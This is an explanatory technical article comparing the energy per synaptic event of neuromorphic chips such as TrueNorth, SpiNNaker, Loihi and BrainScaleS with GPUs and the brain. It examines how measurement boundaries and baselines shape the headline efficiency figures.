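# What neuromorphic chips show about the computational efficiency of the brain

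## Spiking chips and the question they are used to answer

Neuromorphic computing is the design of hardware that copies features of nervous systems. Most neuromorphic chips run spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief all-or-nothing signals, and most keep memory close to the circuits that use it. Well-known examples are IBM's TrueNorth, the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker and Intel's Loihi. Engineers build these chips mainly to save energy.

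A human brain runs on about 20 watts. One possible explanation is that its way of computing is efficient regardless of the material that carries it out. If so, silicon that computes in the same way should use far less energy than ordinary silicon for the same task, and energy measurements on neuromorphic chips can test that. These measurements are also relevant to whether it makes sense to express the brain's work in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), a common unit for rating computers.

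### Neurons, spikes and a minimal model

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. A neuron gathers signals from other neurons, and when their combined effect crosses a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about 100 millivolts. The spike travels to every synapse the neuron makes with other cells. The strength of each synapse, called its weight, determines how far the spike pushes the receiving neuron towards or away from its threshold.

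A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses an average rate of 0.7 spikes per second, at which a typical neuron is silent nearly all the time. It uses a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron.

Most spiking chips use a drastically simplified neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It goes back to 1907, when Louis Lapicque applied currents to the nerve of a frog's leg and timed the twitch. He concluded that the nerve behaves roughly like a resistor and a capacitor wired together: charge builds up as current flows in, and leaks away when it stops. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, write the model in discrete time steps as

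U[t] = β·U[t−1] + W·X[t] − θ·S[t−1]

Here U is the neuron's internal state, its membrane potential. The factor β, below 1, is the share of the potential that survives from one step to the next. X is 1 if an input spike arrives and 0 if not, and W is the weight of the synapse. When U exceeds the threshold θ, the neuron sends a spike (S = 1), and the last term then subtracts θ at the following step. With β = 0.9, W = 0.5 and θ = 1, and a neuron that starts at zero, a short run looks like this:

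| Step | Input spike | Potential | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.50 | none |
| 2 | yes | 0.95 | none |
| 3 | no | 0.86 | none |
| 4 | yes | 1.27 | spike |
| 5 | no | 0.14 | none |

At step 2, for instance, the potential is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.5 = 0.95, just below the threshold. Some of it leaks away at step 3, and the input at step 4 raises it above the threshold. Three inputs within four steps are enough to make this neuron fire. Inputs ten steps apart would never make it fire, because the potential would not rise above about 0.77. So both the number and the timing of inputs matter, and the neuron has to store its state between them.

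### The same job on a GPU

A layer of a conventional neural network also computes weighted sums, but its inputs are ordinary numbers, and in the simplest networks nothing carries over from one input to the next. Fono, Singh and colleagues (2025) write in *Sustainable AI* that spiking units work asynchronously, send binary signals and have a changing internal state, whereas conventional layers run synchronously, one after another, and pass on real numbers.

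A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the standard chip for AI, computes the layer as a dense matrix multiplication, paced by a clock. By default, it multiplies every weight by its input, even when the input is zero. If 20 inputs spike at a given step, a spiking layer of the same size uses only the 20,000 weights attached to those inputs.

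The GPU also has to fetch the weights. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory outside the processor and a 50-megabyte cache on the chip. A language model with 10 billion one-byte weights fills 10 gigabytes, so nearly all of it must stream in from main memory each time the model runs. Operators reduce the fetching per input by batching, which means processing many inputs together so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. Olin-Ammentorp gives a rough model of the energy per token (a word or piece of a word) as m + k/b, where b is the batch size, or the number of inputs processed together. The fixed energy k, mostly for loading weights, is divided across the batch, while each token still adds its own energy m. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports measurements on H100 and H200 GPUs that are consistent with this model, with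 larger batches able to lower the energy per token.

Batching adds delay, which is usually acceptable in a data centre with thousands of users. An animal with one stream of sensations has nothing to batch, so a GPU at batch size 1 is often a fairer comparison with its brain.

### Three borrowed features

The first feature neuromorphic chips take from the brain is event-driven operation, in which circuits work when a spike arrives and otherwise idle. Ideally, power then rises and falls with the number of events. *Darwin3* (2023), a large digital chip, even shuts down its memories during idle phases. In practice, no chip's power falls to zero, because transistors leak current while they wait and many designs still update every neuron at every time step, even when there are no spikes.

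Placing memory beside computation is meant to reduce the energy used to move data, which on most estimates exceeds the energy used for arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts a 16-bit floating-point operation at about 150 femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ joules) and a read from main memory at about 5 picojoules (pJ, 10⁻¹² joules) per bit. Fetching one 16-bit weight therefore takes about 80 pJ, more than 500 times the energy of the arithmetic done with it. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, find a similar imbalance that has grown over time. As manufacturing moved from the 45-nanometre generation to 7 nanometres, the energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 pJ, while a 64-bit access to standard off-chip memory stayed near 1,300 pJ. The stacked memory used on AI accelerators uses less energy,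 at 250 to 450 pJ, but still far more than the arithmetic.

Moving memory closer to the processor does not always save energy. Lee and Bruck cite UPMEM, a company that puts simple, non-spiking processors inside memory chips. The company reported a twentyfold gain in power efficiency, but an independent evaluation of the hardware found energy savings of 11 to 20% on some database operations and a 58% increase on others. The idea is also not limited to brain-inspired chips. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, calls Google's tensor processing unit a beautiful example of it. That chip is a conventional AI accelerator that passes data directly between neighbouring multipliers.

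The remaining feature is sparse signals. According to *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (Yousefzadeh, 2025), usually 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment. A silent neuron sends nothing, so an event-driven chip can skip both the arithmetic and the memory reads that its output would have caused. Spikes also simplify the remaining arithmetic. A spike's value is always 1, so the receiving circuit adds the weight to the potential without multiplying. *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) quotes figures from the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz of 1.1 to 3.7 pJ for a floating-point multiplication and 0.4 to 0.9 pJ for an addition. The saving is useful but small compared with the energy needed to read main memory, so most of the benefit of sparsity has to come from skipping those reads.

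A spike on a digital chip is also more complicated than a pulse on a nerve. Neurons on a chip share wires, so each spike travels as a packet of data with an address. These addresses take up memory. TrueNorth uses 26 bits per neuron to specify a single destination core, and routing information fills about a quarter of all memory in NeuronFlow, another design. Yousefzadeh found that on SENECA, his own group's chip, moving packets used few resources compared with processing them.

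### From Mead's analog circuits to digital chips

The field began with an energy calculation. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, spent the 1980s building analog circuits that imitate neural tissue, including "silicon retinas" that respond to contrast much as an eye does. He coined the word "neuromorphic" around 1990. His 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* compared the computers of the day with the brain. A microprocessor performed about 10 million operations per second on one watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. Mead assumed that the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving ten pulses per second, and runs on a few watts. It would then perform 10¹⁶ operations per second at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules each, making it a billion times more efficient than the microprocessor.

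Mead thought digital computers wasted energy because of how engineers used transistors, not because nerve cells were better components. Switching a single transistor took only a millionth of the energy of a full digital operation, and he expected transistors to come within range of the nervous system's efficiency in ten years. Of that millionfold difference, a factor of about 100 came from charging wires to move data, and a factor of 10,000 came from the number of transistors that switched in each operation. Designers could recover the factor of 100 in digital or analog hardware by keeping data local. To recover the factor of 10,000, Mead wanted to use the transistor's physics to compute, instead of reducing every signal to ones and zeros and rebuilding multiplication out of logic gates. By his count, his retina chips used about 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, about 10,000 times less than digital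 designs in the same technology but 100,000 times more than the brain.

The figure of a billion depends on uncertain numbers. With Olin-Ammentorp's firing rate and a 20-watt brain, one spike arriving at one synapse requires between 29 and 290 fJ, roughly 300 to 3,000 times Mead's figure. The calculation also equates a microprocessor's operation with a pulse at a synapse, though the two may not do the same amount of computational work.

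Later designers mostly chose digital circuits. SpiNNaker is an array of small general-purpose ARM processors. TrueNorth and Loihi simulate neurons in digital circuits that run asynchronously, and *Introducing "Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering"* (2021) gives Loihi's capacity as up to 130,000 neurons on 128 cores. According to Yousefzadeh, the reasons for the shift were practical, since digital designs benefit from each new manufacturing generation and engineers can reuse their parts, while analog circuits need a complete redesign each time and become more vulnerable to noise as they shrink. The meaning of "neuromorphic" broadened accordingly, from circuits that emulate the biophysics of neurons to a wide range of brain-inspired hardware and software.

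Digital spiking chips are designed to gain Mead's factor of 100 through locality, and they add event-driven operation and sparsity. They do not use the analog computation behind his factor of 10,000, so results from TrueNorth, SpiNNaker and Loihi test only part of his claim.

### What the units measure

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. The basic step of a conventional network is the multiply-accumulate (MAC), one multiplication and one addition, which counts as two FLOPs. The 1,000-by-1,000 layer described above needs a million MACs, or two million FLOPs, per input. The energy used per FLOP varies, even within one chip. According to *TokenJoule* (2026), a FLOP in a modern GPU's general vector units uses about 18 times as much energy as one in its specialised matrix units.

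The usual unit for spiking hardware is the synaptic event, or synaptic operation, which is the delivery of one spike to one receiving neuron. A spike from a neuron with 1,000 outgoing synapses causes 1,000 synaptic events. Researchers often estimate the total number of events instead of counting them. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) uses the standard method, which multiplies the number of spikes S by the mean number of outgoing synapses K, then divides the recorded energy E of the run by the result to get the energy per event.

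energy per synaptic event = E / (S × K)

The result depends heavily on what E includes. *Dynamic Power Management for Neuromorphic Many-Core Systems* (2019) distinguishes the total energy divided by all events from the incremental energy of one more event. A hypothetical chip might draw 1 watt when idle and use 10 pJ for each additional event. At a billion events per second, its total energy per event is 1,010 pJ. At a tenth of that activity, the total rises to 10,010 pJ per event, while the incremental energy is still 10 pJ. Both measures are correct, but the average makes quiet networks look less efficient, even though quietness is one of the features these chips copy from the brain.

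An energy figure also depends on the measurement boundary, that is, whether it covers the circuit alone, the chip, the board or the whole system at the wall socket. For Spikey, a small analog chip described in *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* (2014), figures from one experiment differ almost a hundredfold. The full system drew about 6 watts and the chip less than 0.6, while the network produced about 700 million synaptic events per second. That is nearly 9 nanojoules (nJ, 10⁻⁹ joules) per event for the system and just under 1 nJ for the chip. The estimate for synaptic transmission alone, without the communication circuits around it, was about 0.1 nJ. The SpiNNaker measurements in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) are at the wide end of current practice, since they come from a wall-socket meter and include power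 supplies and cooling fans.

Synaptic events don't convert one-for-one into FLOPs. An event on a spiking chip is typically one addition, often on small integers, where a conventional network would perform a floating-point MAC. The event count also leaves out the work of updating the neuron. In the model above, each time step requires a multiplication for the leak and a comparison with the threshold, even if no input arrives. If a neuron is updated every millisecond and has 1,000 inputs that each fire once per second, it receives one event per step on average and performs about three operations per event. If the inputs fire a tenth as often, it performs about 21 operations per event.

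The operation count also depends on whether silent connections are included. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), a community effort to standardise neuromorphic tests, reports both dense operations, which include every zero, and effective operations, which skip them. One of its baselines, a small spiking network that predicts movement from 192 channels of a monkey's recorded brain activity, needs 9,700 dense operations per step but only 551 effective additions. Its FLOP count per step could reasonably be 19,400, if each dense operation is treated as a MAC (two FLOPs), or 551, if only effective additions are counted.

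Real synapses make the conversion even harder because they release chemical transmitter over time and partly at random. Olin-Ammentorp concedes that treating this as a single multiplication is reductive. Anyone who estimates the brain's FLOP/s has to decide how much of that detail counts as computing.

### The inference, and three gaps that it runs together

Neuromorphic chips share parts of the brain's style of computing but not its materials or size. If they use almost as little energy as the brain on the same work, that style probably explains much of the brain's efficiency. If they use far more, the explanation lies in the brain's materials (ions and membranes instead of transistors), its scale, algorithms that nobody has yet copied, or a faulty comparison.

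A spiking chip may beat an older processor simply because it was made with newer manufacturing technology, so a good result is evidence for the brain's style of computing only if the conventional hardware is of a similar generation. A poor result is even harder to interpret, because the chips copy the brain only in part. Digital chips leave out analog physics, and their cores typically share one fast circuit among many simulated neurons to save silicon, which the brain does not do. A poor result might therefore mean that this style of computing is less efficient than supposed, or that the chip lacks the features that make it efficient.

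"The same work" can also mean at least three things. The narrowest comparison is between the energy of one spike at a synapse and the energy of one arithmetic operation. Mead made this comparison, but the brain's advantage on it is no longer anywhere near a factor of a billion. The 150 fJ quoted above for a 16-bit operation already falls within the 29 to 290 fJ range for a synaptic event, if one ignores the energy used to fetch the numbers. Olin-Ammentorp surveyed 170 AI accelerators and found that most were still less efficient than even the low estimate for the brain, although some that use 4- or 8-bit integers approach or exceed that estimate.

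A broader comparison measures the energy different machines use to run the same model, with identical neurons and connections and matching activity. Because every machine does the same amount of work, this avoids most of the problems with units. It cannot show that the model does anything useful, or that it captures what the corresponding piece of brain does.

The comparison closest to what people usually mean by efficiency is how much energy each machine needs to do the same task equally well, using whatever algorithm suits it. Yik and colleagues argue for testing hardware this way, on whole systems, with data preparation included. Olin-Ammentorp tries a version of this comparison for language. A person speaking 200 words per minute on a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word, and large language models on current GPUs use less. However, the brain's figure includes the energy it uses for seeing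 and keeping the body alive, and the GPU figure relies on batching. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the words are equally good. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that the brain is more efficient overall.

A system that leads on one of these measures may not lead on another. Yik and colleagues made their movement-prediction network more accurate by feeding it a longer stretch of recorded activity and normalising the inputs, but this raised its number of effective operations about a hundredfold. Hardware whose synaptic events use very little energy could lose its whole advantage through such an increase.

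## Energy per synaptic event on individual chips

Designers of spiking chips most often report efficiency as the energy per synaptic event. Published values range from about 20 nJ on SpiNNaker to about 0.3 pJ on a recent small design, a factor of about 75,000. The values differ partly because the chips do different things when a spike arrives, and partly because of how busy each chip was and what its designers included in the figure.

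### TrueNorth

IBM designed TrueNorth to simulate one family of neurons in fixed digital circuits. The chip has 5.4 billion transistors arranged in 4,096 cores, with a million neurons and 256 million synapses in all (Merolla, Arthur and Alvarez-Icaza, *Science*, 2014). It drew 63 milliwatts (mW) while processing video at 30 frames per second. Samsung made it on a 28-nanometre process, according to the project's leader (Modha, *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, 2014).

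Each TrueNorth core contains a crossbar, a grid of 256 input lines and 256 neurons. A single bit at each crossing records whether a synapse connects that line to that neuron. An arriving spike carries the number of an input line and waits for 1 to 15 time steps of a millisecond each. The core then reads the line's row of 256 bits, and every neuron with a 1 in that row adds a weight to its potential. *TrueHappiness* (2016) explains that each input line belongs to one of four types and each neuron holds a 9-bit weight for each type, so TrueNorth doesn't store a separate weight for each synapse. The core also applies the leak, checks every potential against its threshold and sends out new spikes. A single physical circuit does this for all 256 neurons in turn.

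A synaptic event on TrueNorth is therefore a one-bit lookup and an addition of small whole numbers, with all the data inside the core. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) and other sources give the usual energy figure of 26 pJ per event. Another widely quoted figure, 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, is equivalent to 22 pJ per operation, so the two figures probably describe slightly different operating conditions.

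*Spiking Neural Network Integrated Circuits* (2022), a review, gives TrueNorth's efficiency as 400 billion operations per second per watt, or 2.5 pJ per operation, much better than the more familiar 46 billion. It lists a maximum throughput of just under 60 billion operations per second, which would take about 150 mW at that efficiency. At 46 billion per watt and a typical 65 mW, the chip performs about 3 billion operations per second. If both figures are right, a twentyfold increase in operations little more than doubles the power. Much of TrueNorth's power must then be fixed, so the energy per operation falls as the network gets busier.

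IBM's later NorthPole chip (2023) keeps memory beside computation but runs conventional neural networks rather than spiking ones. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, list it at 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 74 watts, or 0.37 pJ per operation.

### SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2

SpiNNaker simulates neurons in software, so researchers can change the neuron model by rewriting the program, which they cannot do with TrueNorth's fixed circuits. Each chip is made on a 130-nanometre process and has 18 small ARM cores, which together can simulate about 16,000 neurons on up to 1 watt. Each spike travels as a packet containing its source address. A router on each chip looks up that address and copies the packet to every neighbouring chip and local core that needs it. The packet interrupts the receiving core, which fetches the relevant list of synapses from a larger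 memory outside the core and adds each weight to the right neuron's input. A timer regularly prompts the core to update its neurons.

*Power, Energy and Speed of Embedded and Server Multi-Cores* (Paolucci, Ammendola and colleagues, 2015) cites 20 nJ per event for this chip. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* cites another early figure of 110 nJ. It also cites a 2018 simulation of a piece of cortex that used 5.9 microjoules (µJ) per event, almost 300 times the lower figure. Researchers had spread that model thinly over six circuit boards and slowed it to a twentieth of real time, so the boards drew baseline power for longer and processed few events per second. Better software later reduced the energy to about 0.6 µJ per event on the same type of chip.

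SpiNNaker2 keeps the same approach on a 22-nanometre process. Its 152 ARM cores are more capable than its predecessor's. The chip has room for 150,000 neurons, and the current software keeps all synapses in memory inside the cores. Arriving spikes now collect in a queue instead of interrupting the processor. Once per time step, the core wakes, processes the queue, updates its neurons and goes back to sleep.

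Measurements by Scholze and colleagues allow an estimate of the energy per event, which they do not report. With 1,024 neurons per core and a time step of 1 millisecond, each core can process up to 12 million events per second, and the whole chip about 1.8 billion. The chip draws 1.25 watts when a general test program keeps every core fully busy at the same clock speed. Dividing the power by the event rate gives about 0.7 nJ per event. This figure is approximate because the chip may draw somewhat more or less power when running spiking code.

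At 300 million clock cycles per second, a core takes about 25 cycles per event, including the event's share of neuron updates. Each cycle uses about 27 pJ, roughly as much as an entire event on TrueNorth. During those 25 cycles, the core runs instructions that find the target neuron, load its input, add the weight and store the result, while TrueNorth has most of those steps built into its circuits.

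SpiNNaker2 also contains fixed circuits for conventional neural networks. Scholze and colleagues measured 4.56 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 2.2 watts on matrix multiplications with all data already on the chip, or about 1 pJ per MAC. A synaptic event in software on the same chip, at the same voltage, uses roughly 700 times as much energy, even though its arithmetic is simpler.

### Loihi and Loihi 2

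Intel's Loihi, published in 2018, is more flexible than TrueNorth but still has dedicated circuits for neurons and synapses. According to *Loihi Architecture overview* (Davies, 2019), the chip has 2.07 billion transistors on 60 square millimetres and is made on a 14-nanometre process. It can hold up to 128 million synapses.

When a spike reaches a Loihi core, a routing table maps its address to a list in the core's memory. Each entry contains a target neuron, a weight of 1 to 9 bits and a delay. The core adds the weight to a running total for that neuron, in the slot for the time step when the input is due. At each step, neurons take in their totals, and those above threshold send spikes to other cores. The cores have no common clock, so they exchange messages to confirm that all spikes have arrived before moving on to the next step.

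Loihi can also learn while it runs. Each core keeps fading records, called traces, of recent spikes on both sides of a synapse, and a short user-supplied program combines those traces to adjust the weight. For example, it can strengthen a synapse whose input tends to arrive just before the receiving neuron fires. *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021) also lists support for rewards, random noise and neurons with several compartments. All of these features take up memory and circuitry that TrueNorth does without.

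*Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices* (2020) lists Loihi at 23.6 pJ per synaptic operation at 0.75 volts. This is slightly lower than TrueNorth's 26 pJ, but the two figures have different origins. In *Theoretical Energy Usage Loihi*, a neural-modelling forum user named Justin describes the energy table in Intel's 2018 paper as simulated, with separate entries for synapse updates, neuron updates and spikes. The total for a running network would include all of these plus the chip's idle power. Davies's slides give about 4 pJ for a synaptic operation in silicon but don't define what the figure includes.

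Loihi 2 followed in 2021. It has up to a million neurons and was made on an early version of the Intel 4 process. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* describes synaptic operations up to five times faster than on the first Loihi, and neurons that users can program with short sequences of instructions. Spikes on Loihi 2 can carry whole numbers, which the receiving core multiplies by the weight, so a synaptic event can be a multiply-accumulate, whereas on TrueNorth it was only an addition.

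Some networks barely change how much power Loihi 2 draws. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), the chip drew between 0.505 and 0.507 watts when simulating a worm's nervous system at three different sizes. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) likewise attributes the chip's steady power on image-processing networks to static draw, the power it uses even when idle. On a small or quiet network, the events themselves therefore account for little of the energy used. At half a watt, Loihi 2 would have to process about 21 billion events per second to bring the static energy alone down to 23.6 pJ per event.

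On Loihi 2, the smallest worm simulation used 0.105% of the energy that the same model used on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer, and the largest used 0.046%. Almost all of the saving came from speed, because Loihi 2 ran the models 514 to 1,211 times faster and the Jetson drew less than twice as much power.

### BrainScaleS and other analog designs

BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, models neurons with physical circuits instead of simulating them with arithmetic. When a spike arrives, a synapse circuit releases a pulse of current onto a capacitor, whose voltage represents the membrane potential. The membrane's leak is also a physical current. These small circuits respond much faster than a cell membrane, so the system runs about 10,000 times faster than biology. The full machine uses whole silicon wafers, each with 384 chips.

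Its forerunner was Spikey, the small analog chip whose energy per event ranged from nearly 9 nJ to about 0.1 nJ depending on what the measurement included. The experiment behind those figures ran ten seconds of biological activity in a thousandth of a second, which greatly reduced the energy per event. At biological speed, the same network would have produced only about 67,500 events per second, and if the chip still drew 0.6 watts, each event would have used about 9 µJ instead of 1 nJ. *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* also notes that most of the chip's power went to digital communication circuits outside the analog network.

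BrainScaleS-2, the current generation, keeps the accelerated analog neurons and adds learning circuits. *An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array* (2018) reports that a prototype used at most 790 ± 170 pJ per output spike. A neuron may receive many synaptic events before it fires, so this figure is not directly comparable with the per-event figures for TrueNorth or Loihi. The prototype was small, and its designers expected a larger chip to use less energy per spike.

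The same paper cites 941 pJ per synaptic event for Neurogrid, an analog system from Stanford, about 36 times TrueNorth's figure. *Spiking Neural Network Integrated Circuits* attributes this to the routing of spikes between Neurogrid's chips. Analog designs are not always worse than digital ones, since *Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices* gives 17 pJ for DYNAP-SE, another chip with analog neurons. But none of these figures shows anything close to the 10,000-fold gain that Mead hoped for from analog physics. Analog circuits can make the neuron itself very efficient, but they don't reduce the energy used by the digital circuits that carry its spikes.

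### Why the figures differ so much

The table shows the main figures with their process nodes and measurement boundaries.

| Chip | Process node | Energy per event | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 130 nm | 20 nJ | Estimated electrical power, without wall-socket losses |
| Spikey | 180 nm | up to 1 nJ | Measured power of the whole chip |
| SpiNNaker2 | 22 nm | about 0.7 nJ | Measured chip power divided by peak event rate |
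| TrueNorth | 28 nm | 26 pJ | Chip in real-time operation |
| Loihi | 14 nm | 23.6 pJ | Simulated energy of the synaptic operation |

SpiNNaker uses about 770 times as much energy per synaptic event as TrueNorth. SpiNNaker2 helps explain the gap because it is programmable like SpiNNaker but made with a process close to TrueNorth's. It uses about 29 times less energy per event than SpiNNaker, partly because of the newer process and partly because it keeps synapses inside the cores and handles spikes more efficiently. It still uses about 26 times as much as TrueNorth, probably mostly because it is programmable. This split is rough, since the SpiNNaker2 estimate assumes a fully loaded chip, but it suggests that the newer hardware and the fixed circuits matter about equally.

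A newer manufacturing process doesn't guarantee lower energy per synaptic event. Loihi used a newer process than TrueNorth, but its energy per event was almost the same. Intel appears to have used the improvement largely for more precise weights, delays and learning. The two chips' events are therefore not equivalent, and neither are those of many other pairs of designs. *An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array* warns against comparing its 6-bit synapses, which can learn, with TrueNorth's 1-bit crossbar or Neurogrid's shared analog synapses.

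A chip's activity can affect its energy per event as much as its design does. If SpiNNaker2 received one-hundredth of its maximum event rate, its energy per event would be at least 13 nJ, because the chip draws 0.235 watts even with all its cores asleep at low voltage. Lowering the voltage doesn't always save energy. Scholze and colleagues ran a gesture-recognition network in a low-voltage mode, a high-voltage mode and an adaptive mode that raised the voltage only in cores with many spikes to process. The low-voltage mode used the most energy, 2.01 joules for one second of input, because it took three times as long. The high-voltage mode used 1.02 joules and the adaptive mode used 0.74.

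Some energy estimates cover less than a whole chip. *Understanding Spike Encoding across IoT Sensing Modalities* (2026) uses a common method, counting operations, and assigns 0.9 pJ to each addition and 4.6 pJ to each MAC. These values are for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic on a 45-nanometre process. The estimate excludes memory, data transfers, background power and updates to the neurons' state. For comparison, a 0.9 pJ addition would account for less than 4% of TrueNorth's 26 pJ per synaptic event, and TrueNorth's additions are simpler than floating-point ones. Most of TrueNorth's energy must therefore go to memory, control, communication and idle power.

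Simulations of a chip before manufacture include more of its energy use, but not always all of it. *Open the box of digital neuromorphic processor* (2023) gives energies for individual instructions, including the memory that holds them, but leaves out the control processor and the network that carries spikes, on the grounds that each spike causes many synaptic operations, which therefore account for most of the energy. This is reasonable for neurons with many outgoing connections, but less so for neurons with few.

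*LOKI* (2025) reports the lowest figure here, 0.266 pJ per synaptic operation on a 22-nanometre process. The figure comes from a detailed simulation of the circuit's switching activity at 0.59 volts, not from a manufactured chip. The design is a single 256-by-256 crossbar, so it has no large network to carry spikes between cores. In a layer of 256 neurons, each incoming spike counts as 256 operations. The result shows how efficient a small, specialised and busy circuit could be, but not what a chip the size of TrueNorth would achieve with the same circuits.

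At the opposite extreme, *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) defines energy per synaptic event by the power drawn at the wall socket, including power used for communication between machines. This is the fairest measure for comparing complete systems, but it includes power used by parts of research hardware that a commercial product might not need. Loihi, for example, needs a separate programmable chip to translate between its spikes and an ordinary computer's data. Davies and colleagues note that this extra chip adds both power use and delay, and that a commercial version of Loihi would have the interface built in.

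Even the number of events depends partly on how they are defined. According to *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026), the chip skips operations whose weight is zero, but if the weights are stored as a full matrix, the core still reads every zero. In one of the paper's tests, each neuron connects to exactly one other. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a network of this type stored as a full matrix would require reading a million weights to perform 1,000 operations. Memory reads would use most of the energy, so the energy per operation would appear very high. Counting the zeros as operations, as designers of dense crossbars may do, would make the same chip's energy per event appear a thousand times lower.

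### How the baseline sets TrueNorth's headline ratio

When IBM introduced TrueNorth, press coverage republished by Portside reported that the chip used 176,000 times less energy than a traditional processor and over 700 times less than specialised hardware for neural networks. The smaller ratio matches a comparison with SpiNNaker, whose 20 nJ per synaptic event is 769 times TrueNorth's 26 pJ. IBM's conference abstract, *Real-Time Scalable Cortical Computing at 46 Giga-Synaptic OPS/Watt*, reports an energy reduction of about 100,000 times for the complete computation.

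The traditional processor was an Intel Core i7 running Compass, a program that reproduces TrueNorth's behaviour spike for spike. Paolucci and colleagues give its energy as 5.7 µJ per event, excluding the computer's idle power. That is about 219,000 times TrueNorth's 26 pJ, a ratio of the same order of magnitude as the press figure.

Paolucci and colleagues measured the energy their own simulator used on two other machines. They simulated three seconds of activity in a network of 10,000 neurons, which produced 235 million synaptic events. A server with two Intel Xeon processors took 9.1 seconds at 253 watts, and a pair of small boards with ARM processors took 30 seconds at 17.6 watts. Measured at the wall socket, the server used 9.8 µJ per event and the boards used 2.2 µJ. Excluding idle power, as IBM's comparison did, would have reduced the boards' figure by half and the server's by three-quarters.

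The next table shows these baselines divided by TrueNorth's 26 pJ. It also includes the Nvidia RTX 4090, a 2022 consumer GPU that Senk and colleagues list at 0.074 µJ per event on a cortical model.

| Baseline | Energy per event | Ratio to TrueNorth |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon server, at the wall | 9.8 µJ | 377,000 |
| Core i7 running Compass, without idle power | 5.7 µJ | 219,000 |
| ARM boards, at the wall | 2.2 µJ | 85,000 |
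| ARM boards, without idle power | 1.1 µJ | 42,000 |
| RTX 4090, at the wall | 0.074 µJ | 2,800 |
| SpiNNaker | 0.020 µJ | 770 |

The ratio varies almost 500-fold even though TrueNorth's figure is the same in every row. The machines also did different work. The simulator used by Paolucci and colleagues stores synapses as floating-point numbers and allows thousands per neuron, while TrueNorth has one-bit synapses and a few hundred per neuron. Part of TrueNorth's advantage over general-purpose computers therefore comes from doing a simpler job.

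Compass is a particularly favourable baseline for TrueNorth because it uses a general-purpose processor to simulate the details of another chip, which few people would do if they only wanted the network's output. The ratio of 176,000 is good evidence that dedicated circuits simulate spiking neurons far more efficiently than a 2009-era CPU, but much weaker evidence about how efficient it is to compute with spikes.

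### A spike beside a floating-point operation

The obvious alternative to a spiking chip is a GPU running a conventional network. Nvidia's H100 has a board power of up to 700 watts and a peak rate of about 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s for dense matrices. Dividing one by the other gives

700 W / (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) ≈ 0.7 pJ per FLOP

or about 1.4 pJ per MAC. TrueNorth's 26 pJ per event is about 18 times as much, Loihi's 23.6 pJ is 17 times as much, and the estimate for SpiNNaker2 is roughly 500 times as much.

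This comparison favours the GPU in two ways. The H100 dates from 2022 and uses a far more advanced manufacturing process than TrueNorth, and its peak rate assumes that data always arrives in time to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Even so, the comparison shows that an individual synaptic event on these neuromorphic chips does not use unusually little energy. If they save energy, they must do so by performing fewer operations or by keeping their circuits busier on small workloads.

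In the earlier example of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an H100 at its peak rate would use about 1.4 µJ for the million MACs, whatever the inputs are. If only 20 inputs spike, a chip with TrueNorth's energy per event would use less, 0.52 µJ for the 20,000 events, even though each event takes 18 times the energy of a MAC. But a spiking network may need several time steps to reach an answer. With 20 input spikes in every step, its total would pass the H100's 1.4 µJ on the third step.

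A GPU also rarely reaches its peak efficiency on small jobs. Scholze and colleagues compared SpiNNaker2 with an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, on individual layers of conventional networks in 8-bit arithmetic. Two of their tests used weight matrices of the same size, 3,072 by 768. One applied the matrix to 512 inputs at once and the other to a single input. Dividing the measured energy by the number of useful MACs gives the following:

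| Test | A100 | SpiNNaker2 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 inputs | 3.5 pJ per MAC | 14 pJ per MAC |
| 1 input | 1,120 pJ per MAC | 320 pJ per MAC |

The GPU's energy per MAC rose more than 300-fold when it processed only one input. Its software required a batch of at least 17, so most of its arithmetic was wasted, but counting all 17 inputs still gives about 66 pJ per MAC. SpiNNaker2 used four times as much energy as the A100 on the large batch and less than a third as much on the single input. SpiNNaker2 did not use spikes in either test. Its advantage on the single input came from drawing less than a watt, while the GPU drew over 100 watts for a job too small to use its full capacity.

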